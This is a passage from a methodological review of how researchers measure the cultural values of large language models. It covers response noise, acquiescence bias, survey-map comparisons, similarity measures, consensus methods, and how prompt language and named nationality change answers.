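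The 42% also depends on which models were tested. Nine of the 12 have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and they account for 40 of the 49 failures. Among the three commercial models, 9 of 30 pairs failed, six of them from GPT-4o. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate for the models most people use, although GPT-4o's result shows that the problem isn't confined to small models.

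The ratio describes a single answer. If one answer has noise of 0.985, the average of 30 answers, each with a new seed and independently chosen wording, has noise of 0.985/√30, or about 0.18. Averaging would make many noisy items usable, provided that the 30 wordings are a fair sample of the ways one might ask.

### Noise measured against countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested, among other things, whether a model's apparent culture stays the same when the format of the question changes. It covered five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the effects of format with the differences between countries. On 180 survey questions, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often had a larger effect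 than that. The paper's formula halves the difference between two formats when each has the same number of answers, so the actual shifts may have been larger. However, averaging over both orders would cancel the effect of reversing the options, so this is mainly evidence against surveys that use a single format.

They also looked for instability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of Hofstede's dimensions, and the models judged 600 pairs. When the models had to give reasons first, their preferences changed greatly on long-term orientation (an effect of 0.770) but hardly at all on power distance (0.015). Asking the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the results. A coach and an employer might reasonably look for different things in a letter, though the researchers had expected the role to make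 no difference.

In a second test, researchers checked whether a match on a few dimensions predicts a match on the others. They had the models fill in Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by similarity. They compared groupings based on some of the six dimensions with the grouping based on all six, using an index on which 1 means identical groups and about 0 means chance. The index was close to 0 with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with enough of them. Human data gave similar results, so it is risky to infer a whole culture from one or two scales, whether the respondents are models or people.

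For the last test, steerability, the models had to answer as people from a particular country would. Their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A prompt that software had optimised on real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison is demanding if the human answers are national averages, because averages lie close together. Even a typical German's answers would be further from Germany's average than France's average is.

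The same paper shows that a single design choice can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

### Asking a statement and its negation

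Steady answers may still say nothing about values. A model that agrees with everything has no noise at all, and repeating or rewording the statement won't expose it. Asking whether it also agrees with the opposite will:

excess = P(agree with the statement) + P(agree with its negation) − 1

If a respondent is consistent and has to agree or disagree, the probabilities of agreeing with a statement and with its negation add up to 1, so the excess over 1 is zero. If a model agrees with "Work is a duty" with probability 0.8 and with "Work is not a duty" with probability 0.6, the excess is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. Assuming that acquiescence adds the same amount to both probabilities, each is 0.2 too high, so the corrected probability of agreeing with the original statement is 0.6. The second statement must be a strict negation of the first. Someone could consistently reject both "Work is a duty" and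 "Work is a private matter", so that pair would not work. If the scale has a neutral option, the two probabilities can add up to less than 1 without any bias.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined 56 post-trained models' answers to 300 personality items. Some items count towards a trait ("I worry about things") and others against it ("I keep my cool"). People who agree more with the first kind tend to agree less with the second. Across 20,993 people, the correlations between the two kinds ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits. Across models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the other.

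The study calculates from these correlations that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to agree. Five models gave the same number for every item, which would give them a perfect score for stability. The items concern personality, and the study's other questionnaires and tasks concern risk, so the percentages may not carry over to cultural values. But response bias can be mistaken for a value in any values questionnaire in which "agree" always counts towards the same pole.

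The evidence on the direction of the bias is mixed. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that nine earlier models generally did not reproduce the biases that survey researchers know from people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish and concluded that in English they are biased towards answering "no". In one version of each question the model had to say whether it agreed with a claim, such as that a contract clause is valid, and in another whether it disagreed. Braun's published counts allow the excess test for this pair, with these results:

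| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

By this test, four of the five models answer "yes" too often in English, the opposite of Braun's conclusion. The results differ because Braun used as a baseline how often the model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. But in the "disagree" version, "no" corresponds to the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version and answered "no" only 1,390 times.

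GPT-4o shows almost no acquiescence bias in English or German but a large one in Polish. The Polish texts and tasks were different, so the language may not be the cause. But if a values survey had the same pattern, a researcher might mistake the model's bias for Polish culture.

### Do rankings survive?

Some researchers argue that comparisons between models hold even though scores move. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Changing the topic, the model's role, the language or the temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A stable order would be enough to say that one model is more secular than another, but not to say how secular either is.

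However, the two options always appeared in the same order. The option that scored a point came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a check of the wording could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore rank high under every condition. Interpreting stable rankings requires balancing the order of the options, just as interpreting stable scores does. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effects, but its records don't include how many scenarios or which models it tested.

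### Are larger, post-trained models steadier?

The strongest reply is that much of the noise comes from small or old models. In an early study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and related questions. Like people, the post-trained models were more consistent on women's rights than on euthanasia.

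The comparison with people somewhat favoured the models. The researchers compared a model's whole probability distributions, so a change from 55% to 45% agreement counted as a small inconsistency. A person gave one answer at a time, so any change counted as a complete reversal.

Moore and colleagues also found that models without post-training were mostly more consistent than their post-trained versions. This may not be evidence against the reply, because the models without post-training may have had less of a position to change. A model that gives every option the same probability is perfectly consistent on this measure, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that models without post-training gave the options nearly equal probabilities.

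Newer results mostly link post-training to more stable answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found post-trained models more stable on factual beliefs in 28 of 36 comparisons. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models rarely changed their stance when researchers reworded questions on which the models agreed, but five models did so on some other issues. GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same stance on every issue. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias in commercial models than in open ones, but more than in the average person.

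*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models' political answers across several prompts and found that post-training had no uniform effect on how often the answers agreed. Post-training raised agreement from 56.9% to 61.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's share of neutral answers also rose, from 3.1% to 22.1%. Post-training can thus make a model less consistent by making it switch between taking a side and staying neutral. A model that always stayed neutral would be perfectly consistent without leaning towards any culture.

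Large current models often give the same answer when a question is reworded, so not all of their answers are noise. But consistency varies by item and by model, and GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-4o-mini in Nguyen and Ahmad's test. Researchers have to measure consistency for the items and models they use.

### A minimum reporting standard

A study that attributes a cultural position to a model should at least do the following:

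- Give the exact prompts, model version, date and temperature, and explain how it turned replies into answers.
- Show the options in balanced order, and ask each statement together with its negation.
- Use several wordings and more than one tone, chosen before seeing any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole design in advance, as many social scientists do.
- Repeat each prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* recommends dozens of samples.
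- Report the spread from each source for every item, and count refusals separately.
- Compare that spread with the difference the study wants to explain, such as the gap between two countries or two prompt languages.

Repeating the same scenario can't replace testing a model on different ones. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on each scenario at temperature zero and got nearly identical answers each time. Treating those runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so they counted each scenario as one observation.

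Nguyen and Ahmad go further and advise leaving out items with a ratio above 1. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten items per model, and the items removed would differ between models. The models' scores would then no longer measure the same thing, so it is better to keep every item and show its uncertainty.

These checks cost little when the answers are short. Testing ten statements and their negations in two option orders, five wordings and three tones, with ten runs of each combination, takes 6,000 prompts. Braun paid $12.38 for about 38,000 answers from GPT-4o. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that reverses the options and changes their labels automatically.

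## Comparing a model's answers with those of human populations

A model's consistent answers are evidence about culture only when researchers compare them with people's answers. The best-known comparison places models alongside countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) does this for OpenAI's models. The version that PNAS Nexus published in September 2024 covers five of them, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

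### From ten answers to a point on the map

The human data came from a merger of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, with 393,536 sets of answers from 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. Five of these, including Egypt and Qatar, had no valid answers to at least one of the map's ten questions, which left 107. Placing a model among them takes four steps:

1. Turn each answer into a number. Happiness runs from 1 for "very happy" to 4 for "not at all happy", for example, while the justifiability of homosexuality runs from 1 to 10.
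2. Standardise each number against the human answers: z = (model's answer − human mean) / human standard deviation. If people rated the importance of God at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, a model's answer of 4 would become −1.
3. Combine the ten z values using the map's own weights and rescaling. The weights come from the human answers, so the model has no influence on the shape of the map.
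4. Average the positions over ten versions of the prompt, then measure the straight-line distance to every country: d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). A model at (2.0, 1.0) would be 1.0 away from a country at (1.4, 0.2).

In the second step, Tao and colleagues standardised against the answers of individual people, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad used country means. Country means have a smaller standard deviation than individual answers. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in the example above, the same answer of 4 would become −2. Coordinates from the two studies are therefore not strictly comparable, although both stretch the axes with the same formula.

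Tao and colleagues found that all five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21) and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24). Jordan was farthest from all three (4.10 to 5.14). The models consistently leaned towards self-expression values but differed more on traditional versus secular values.

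Every point on a map has a nearest country, even a point outside the range of all countries, so the distance matters as much as which country is nearest. GPT-4 was 0.86 from Australia, one of its three closest matches, about four times as far as GPT-4o was from Finland. A close match also doesn't show where a model's values came from. Andorra was a close match for GPT-4o, but its population of fewer than 100,000 is unlikely to have had much influence on the model.

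The map's two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so quite different answers can land on the same point. Suppose accepting homosexuality and signing petitions had equal weights on both axes. A model one standard deviation above average only on the first would land in the same place as a model one standard deviation above average only on the second.

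Another difficulty is that the prompt began "You are an average human being", or a close variant, so the answers may be predictions about people in general rather than the model's own stated positions. They would be poor predictions, since the average person's values are not very similar to a Finn's. Overestimating how secular and tolerant people are is a kind of Western bias, but it is different from endorsing those values.

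### What the replications confirm

In Nguyen and Ahmad's replication, the ten models on the self-expression side had horizontal coordinates from 0.88 to 6.05. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and the Arabic-language model AceGPT-7B, had no position because they refused some questions. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a systematic lean in open models when the prompt named no country.

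On the vertical axis, by contrast, Nguyen and Ahmad's models ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, and four of the ten were in the traditional half, although Protestant European countries are in the secular half. The average of the ten was only 0.39 units from the reference position that Nguyen and Ahmad took from the earlier study, but it combines models that differ on religion and authority. The tone of the prompt also shifts these positions, so the replications support a general lean towards self-expression, but not a resemblance to Finland or any other particular country.

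### Other measures of closeness

Researchers can use many measures other than distance on the map. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* lists 25 earlier studies and names a measure for 16 of them. Those 16 studies used at least eight different measures, most of which fall into three groups.

A comparison of means takes the model's average answer to each question and the country's, and combines the differences. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference over Q questions is

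MSD = (1/Q) Σ (model's mean − country's mean)²

A correlation across items shows whether the model scores high on the same questions as the country, but it ignores the overall level. If a country's means on four questions are 2, 3, 4 and 3 and the model's are 3, 4, 5 and 4, the correlation is 1, although every answer is a full point too high. A correlation can also be high because of views that all countries share. If people everywhere rate family above politics, a model that does the same will correlate well with every country.

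Measures in the third group compare whole distributions. The simplest is the overlap, which adds up the share that the two distributions have in common at each answer. Another is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the ratio of the two probabilities at each answer, and in one common form is

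KL = Σ h(i) · log(h(i) / m(i))

where h(i) is the share of people who give answer i and m(i) is the model's probability of giving it. This becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people do give.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5. Four imaginary models would compare with it as follows:

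| Model's answers | Difference between means | Overlap | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The model that always answers 3 has the same mean as the population, but no one in the population gave that answer. The model that always answers 1 is the better match by overlap, and the two models are equally close to the population by earth mover's distance.

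The appropriate measure depends on the claim. If a researcher wants a model to stand in for a population, its answers need to spread out as people's do. The claim that a model holds a value should not require this spread, because an individual German gives one answer, not the whole range of German opinion. In the example, the model that always answers 3 would be two steps from every person. Comparing it with individuals would show that it resembles none of them, which the comparison of means hides.

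### Matching a country by staying in the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models in 20 languages, each time telling the model to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries. Whichever country the researchers named, the answers stayed near the middle of nearly all six dimensions and varied much less than the countries' real scores.

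This result is compatible with the pronounced lean that Tao and colleagues found, though the two look very different. Their main result came from a prompt that named no country, and the two questionnaires measure different things. The midpoint is also partly a matter of convention, since each Hofstede score includes a constant that shifts it into a convenient range. The small differences between the simulated countries are therefore better evidence than how close their scores are to the midpoint.

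If models give much the same answers for every country, they will match whichever countries happen to be average. India had the smallest gap between real and simulated scores, but Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental, because India's real scores are close to the average of the 20 countries. They corrected for it with a "deviation ratio":

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the 20-country average) / (model's distance from the country)

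Suppose a country lies 5 points from the average and the model misses it by 5. The ratio of distance to error is 1. Another country lies 20 points from the average and the model misses it by 10. Its ratio is 2, although the error is twice as large, because the model's answers have shifted well away from the average toward that country's.

The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Japan, India and Spain scored just above 1, and the other 15 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. A program that ignored the question and always returned the 20-country average would score exactly 1 for every country. By this standard, the models' simulated answers for three quarters of the countries were worse than those of a program with no cultural knowledge.

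### Do a model's answers hang together?

All of these measures treat each question separately, so they miss whether a model links its answers as people do. Jindřich Libovický tested this in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across conversations and once across the people in each of six countries. The formula for the self-correlation distance is

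distance = √( Σ (r_model − r_human)² )

where the sum runs over all pairs of questions. The published values are too small to be this plain sum for 143 questions, so some rescaling must be involved, and the values are informative only in comparison with one another.

On this measure, the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64, between China and Iran, to 0.95, between the United States and Iran. The distances between models and human populations ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. In how its answers related to one another, even the most human-like model therefore differed more from each of these countries than any two of the countries differed from each other.

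The model whose average answers were closest to people's did not have the most human-like correlations between answers. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, its mean squared difference from the US was only 0.022, which is within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between pairs of Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from the US was 1.62, because its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than Americans' are. Llama 3's averages were further from the US, at 0.059, but its self-correlation distance was smaller, at 1.29.

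Averages also depended on the method. When the same Mistral model reasoned and then gave only its most probable output, its difference from the US rose from 0.022 to 0.188. That is more than twice the largest difference between any two of the countries, which was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

Comparing structures has other weaknesses besides using chance variation between conversations in place of differences between people. Each conversation includes the model's earlier answers, which may make its later ones more consistent. If a model has fewer conversations than a country has respondents (the smallest human sample was 1,200 Czechs), sampling error alone will put its correlations further from the human ones. These problems make the exact distances uncertain, but they don't justify inferring a culture from averages, which provide no evidence about structure.

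### Individuals within countries

Comparing a model with individuals avoids the problem of averages that describe nobody. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with all 50,116 respondents to the latest wave of the European Social Survey. The respondents live in 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times in English, and the researchers took its most common answer to each. For every person and question, they calculated

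match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged this over the questions that all ten models had answered.

People in Sweden matched the models best and people in Bulgaria worst, with a gap of 0.09 between their average scores. The widest gap within any single social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims, the highest- and lowest-scoring religious denominations. People with more education, higher incomes and less religious belief also matched the models better.

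Swedes are more likely to be educated, well off and secular, but that doesn't explain why they match the models. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had approximately the same social make-up, the differences between countries hardly shrank.

The researchers also tried to predict how closely each person's answers would match a model's. Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or somewhat less. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model, which left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. Country might matter more in a worldwide sample, where national differences are larger than within Europe.

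The results also depended on which questions counted as being about values. Country explained much less for most models on the 21 items of Schwartz's scale alone than on the full set, which also includes subjects such as same-sex adoption and European unification. National politics and media may have a stronger influence on those subjects.

Moderate answers tend to raise a model's average score. If people were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would get an average match of 0.76, and one that always answered 1 would get 0.60. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint, and these two had the highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708. Their high scores may therefore be due more to these midpoint answers than to any particular similarity to Europeans' views.

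### Does a country have one set of answers?

Using a national average to represent a country's values assumes that people's answers cluster around a shared view. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, is meant to test that assumption. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the method to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 subject areas.

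The method starts from the correlations between people, not between questions. If everyone in a country draws on the same shared set of answers, each person's pattern will resemble everyone else's, and a single underlying factor will explain most of the agreement. The proportion it explains is

VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between N people, in descending order. (An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one underlying pattern.) Each person gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the main pattern. The consensus answer to a question is then the average of everyone's answers, with more weight for people with higher scores.

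For each country, Pothugunta and Lalor gave ten models six versions of a prompt that asked how someone from there would answer. They treated the resulting 60 sets of answers as a small population and compared its consensus with the human one. The results varied a great deal by subject:

- On religious values, the two consensus answers agreed on 80% of questions in the five less ethnically diverse countries and on all of them in the five more diverse ones. But the models agreed with one another more than people did.
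- On science and technology, the models again agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions.
- On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, the models agreed with one another much less than people did. This says little about values, because the questions include how often the respondent's family has gone without food or medicine.

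The models were more unanimous than people on ten of the 12 subjects for the more diverse countries, and on eight of the 12 for the less diverse ones. A model asked to answer for a country therefore tends to make it seem more united than it is. The comparison covers only the difference between models and people, so it doesn't establish which countries have a single shared set of answers.

The formula can also give people high competence scores when they don't share one set of answers. Suppose half of a country answers four questions with 1, 5, 1, 5 and the other half with 5, 1, 5, 1. The correlation between two people is 1 if they are in the same half and −1 if they are not, so one factor explains all the variation. The two halves have opposite signs on that factor, but the published formula for competence drops the signs. Everyone therefore gets the maximum score, and the consensus answer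 to every question is 3, which nobody gave. A test of whether people share one set of answers has to check the signs as well as the proportion of variation explained.

### The objection to survey averages

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) reject surveys altogether as a standard of culture. They define a group's culture as what its members recognise as their own and what binds them together. They argue that surveys sort opinions by factors such as education and class, which mostly have nothing to do with culture in this sense. Their example is fado, a Portuguese style of music that people in Portugal enjoy whatever their level of education. They also object that comparing a model with survey results implies that it can handle at most one culture.

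Their alternative is a set of 327 factual questions that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions are in Portuguese but never mention Portugal. One, for example, asks in what year the republican revolution took place. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 26% correctly, and a version with extra training on Portuguese answered 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 36% to 78% when the prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context, so many of its errors came from not making that assumption rather than from a lack of knowledge.

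The best reply is that these questions test knowledge of Portugal, which a historian in Tokyo or a model could have without sharing any Portuguese values. The fado example is an argument for better survey questions rather than against surveys as such. If people in Portugal enjoy fado regardless of education, a survey that asked about fado would find a large difference between Portugal and other countries and a small one between social groups within Portugal.

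The European results offer some support for this reply, because countries still differed after Wightman and colleagues had evened out education, income and religion. Researchers of human values still disagree about how much such differences matter. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who argue that nations are powerful cultural units. Both can be right, since a modest difference between two countries' averages can be real and stable even when people within each country differ widely.

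International surveys use the same questions in every country, so they leave out whatever matters in only one place. If a model's answers match the Portuguese averages, that shows it resembles Portugal on the questions the survey's designers thought worth asking everywhere, but not that it is culturally Portuguese.

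## What changes when the language of the question changes or a country is named

Most comparisons between models and countries use English questions, and Tao and colleagues warn that their results may depend on that choice. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models answered fairly consistently within one language but could answer the same question differently in English and Chinese.

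Labat and colleagues describe a polyglot, which gives the same set of answers in every language, and a multitude, which gives a different set in each. These are the extreme cases, and people don't always behave like polyglots. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals took a more positive attitude towards mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English rather than Chinese. So answers that vary with the language don't by themselves show that a model contains several sets of values.

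### Eight languages and 5,760 versions of each question

Labat and colleagues used 24 questions from the European Values Study, in the survey's own Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish versions. Fifteen are statements to agree or disagree with, and nine ask how concerned the respondent is about the living conditions of some group, such as neighbours or the unemployed. Each question has five answer options. The researchers used every possible order of the options (120), two kinds of label (letters or numbers) and three endings to the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line), which made 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. For each version, they recorded the label with the highest probability as the single answer.

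More than thirty open models answered ten of the questions. The researchers measured consistency as the share of versions that received a model's most common answer, which would be 20% if the model picked at random. Only seven models scored above 40%, all of them post-trained, and only these went on to the other 14 questions. Their averages over all 24 were:

| Model | Most common of the five answers | Most common of agree, neutral and disagree |
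|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.3% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 66.0% |

A model picking at random would score about 40% in the last column, because two of the five options count as agreement and two as disagreement. Even the most consistent model departed from its usual side in more than a fifth of the versions. That could be noise, or the model could be answering consistently within each language but differently across languages.

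### How much the language tells about the answer

To separate the two, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much less uncertain a model's answer becomes once the language is known:

I(answer; language) = H(answer) − H(answer | language)

H is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 80% of the time in English and 20% of the time in German, and researchers ask equally often in both. Overall it agrees half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Within either language it is −0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. Knowing the language therefore removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty, which is the mutual information. It would be 1 bit if the model always agreed in English and never in German, and zero if it agreed equally often in both. A gap of 60 percentage points would be very large between two countries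 but gives only about a quarter of the maximum, so small values can still matter.

Averaged over the 24 questions, language accounted for between 0.19 bits (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.35 bits (Qwen2.5 7B), out of a maximum of 1.58 bits for three possible answers. The order of the options accounted for 0.21 to 0.26 bits, more than language in four of the seven models. The kind of label and the ending of the prompt never accounted for more than about 0.03 bits.

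That comparison is unfair to language, because there are 120 orders and only eight languages. Each order has just 48 answers, and small groups differ from one another by chance. The researchers therefore normalised the figures:

NMI = 2 · I(answer; X) / (H(answer) + H(X))

X is the prompt feature, either language or order. H(X) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits for language and log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits for order. After this correction, language was more informative than order in all seven models. For example, the values for Llama 3.1 70B were 0.082 for language and 0.050 for order, and those for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.146 for language and 0.060 for order.

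However, this correction would make language look about twice as informative as order even if the two had exactly the same mutual information. Another approach is to subtract the mutual information that chance alone would produce, roughly 0.03 bits for order and 0.002 for language. Language is then still much more informative than order in Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, but only about as informative in Llama 3.1 70B and the two middle-sized Qwen models. So for most of these models, the language of the question matters about as much as the order of the options, or somewhat more. Researchers can cancel the effect of order by averaging over it, but doing the same with language would remove the differences they want to study.

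### Work and family, but not discrimination

Some questions depended on the language much more than others. The table gives the averages for the seven models:

| Statement | Total uncertainty (bits) | Part that language accounts for (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| To fully develop your talents, you need to have a job | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 1.24 | 0.43 |
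| Work should always come first | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| It is a duty to society to have children | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| Work is a duty towards society | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| When jobs are scarce, men have more right to a job than women | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The four most language-dependent statements are all about work or family duty. On the last statement, by contrast, every model's most common answer was disagreement in all eight languages. On the statement about same-sex parents, the most common answer was agreement in every language, except that Qwen2.5 7B was neutral in one. Language can't account for much on these two statements because the answers vary little.

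Unstable answers do not necessarily depend on language. The models' answers varied as much on the statement about environmental threats as on the one about whether work should come first, but language accounted for only 15% of the uncertainty on the first statement, compared with 29% on the second. Even on the statement about talents, more than half of the uncertainty remained within languages. Answers to "work is a duty towards society" depended only moderately on language, which accounted for just 0.08 bits of the uncertainty for Llama 3.1 70B.

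The way answers vary by language often differs from model to model. If the answers in each language reflected its speakers' values, the variation should be similar across models. On the duty to care for an ill parent, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in all eight languages, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly agreed in three and mostly disagreed in five. On the duty to have children, the larger Llama mostly disagreed in six languages, while Qwen2.5 32B was mostly neutral in seven.

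Labat and colleagues conclude that neither hypothesis fits, because the same model can answer one question consistently across languages, like a polyglot, and another differently depending on the language, like a multitude. They did not compare the models' answers with those of Czechs, Germans or Russians, so the study can't show whether the language-specific answers are closer to those of people who speak the language. Five of the 24 questions also name a country or nationality, which changes with the language. The English version of one asks whether employers should prefer British people to immigrants, for example, and the other versions name the corresponding nationality.

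Translation is a further difficulty, even when people do it. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared how seven models rate humans and AI systems in English and Chinese. On two qualities, productivity and emotional perceptiveness, the models rated humans and AI differently only in English. According to a check of the translations, these were the only two qualities whose meaning had shifted in Chinese. The Chinese term for "emotionally perceptive", for instance, stresses consideration for others. But shifts in wording don't explain every difference between the languages, because the ratings of intrinsic worth also differed even though the check had found those translations equivalent.

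### Changing the language or naming the nationality

A researcher who wants Egyptian answers can ask in Arabic, or ask in English and tell the model to answer as an Egyptian. The second method is called cultural prompting. Tao and colleagues found that it could reproduce meaningful differences between countries.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, compared changing the language of the prompt with naming a country. They put 63 items, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey, to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used 11 languages and paired each with one country, except Arabic, which they paired with the Arab countries. Native speakers checked and corrected the prompts. The 2025 preprint of the paper describes four versions of each prompt. Three were in the country's language: one added nothing, one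 told the model to reply from the perspective of a human, and one named a nationality, as in "a Turkish person". The fourth named the nationality in English.

The researchers left the prompt with nothing added out of their main analysis because models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as a machine. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an AI doesn't need leisure. The results for language alone therefore come from prompts that asked for a human perspective. They are evidence of how a model portrays a person in a given language, which may differ from its own stated position.

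For each item, the researchers correlated the human averages in the 11 countries with the model's answers for those countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers rose and fell from country to country exactly as people's do. The averages over all ten models were:

| Prompt | Hofstede's six dimensions | 23 World Values Survey items |
|---|---|---|
| Country's language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
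| Country's language, nationality named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, nationality named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

With only 11 countries, a single correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. But the three prompts rank in the same order for all ten models on both questionnaires, which is hard to explain by chance.

On the World Values Survey items, the answers varied almost as much between languages as they did between nationalities named in English. The correlations for language alone were low because the answers didn't vary in the way that people's answers do. Using a country's language even seems to weaken the match. When the prompt already named the nationality, asking in that country's language instead of English lowered the correlation on Hofstede's dimensions from 0.53 to 0.28.

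When asked how important religion is, the models answered more like people in Egypt and China when an English prompt named the nationality than when the prompt was in Arabic or Chinese. On a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"), people average 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. The models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese. In English, they averaged 1.08 when the prompt named Egyptian nationality and 3.29 when it named Chinese nationality.

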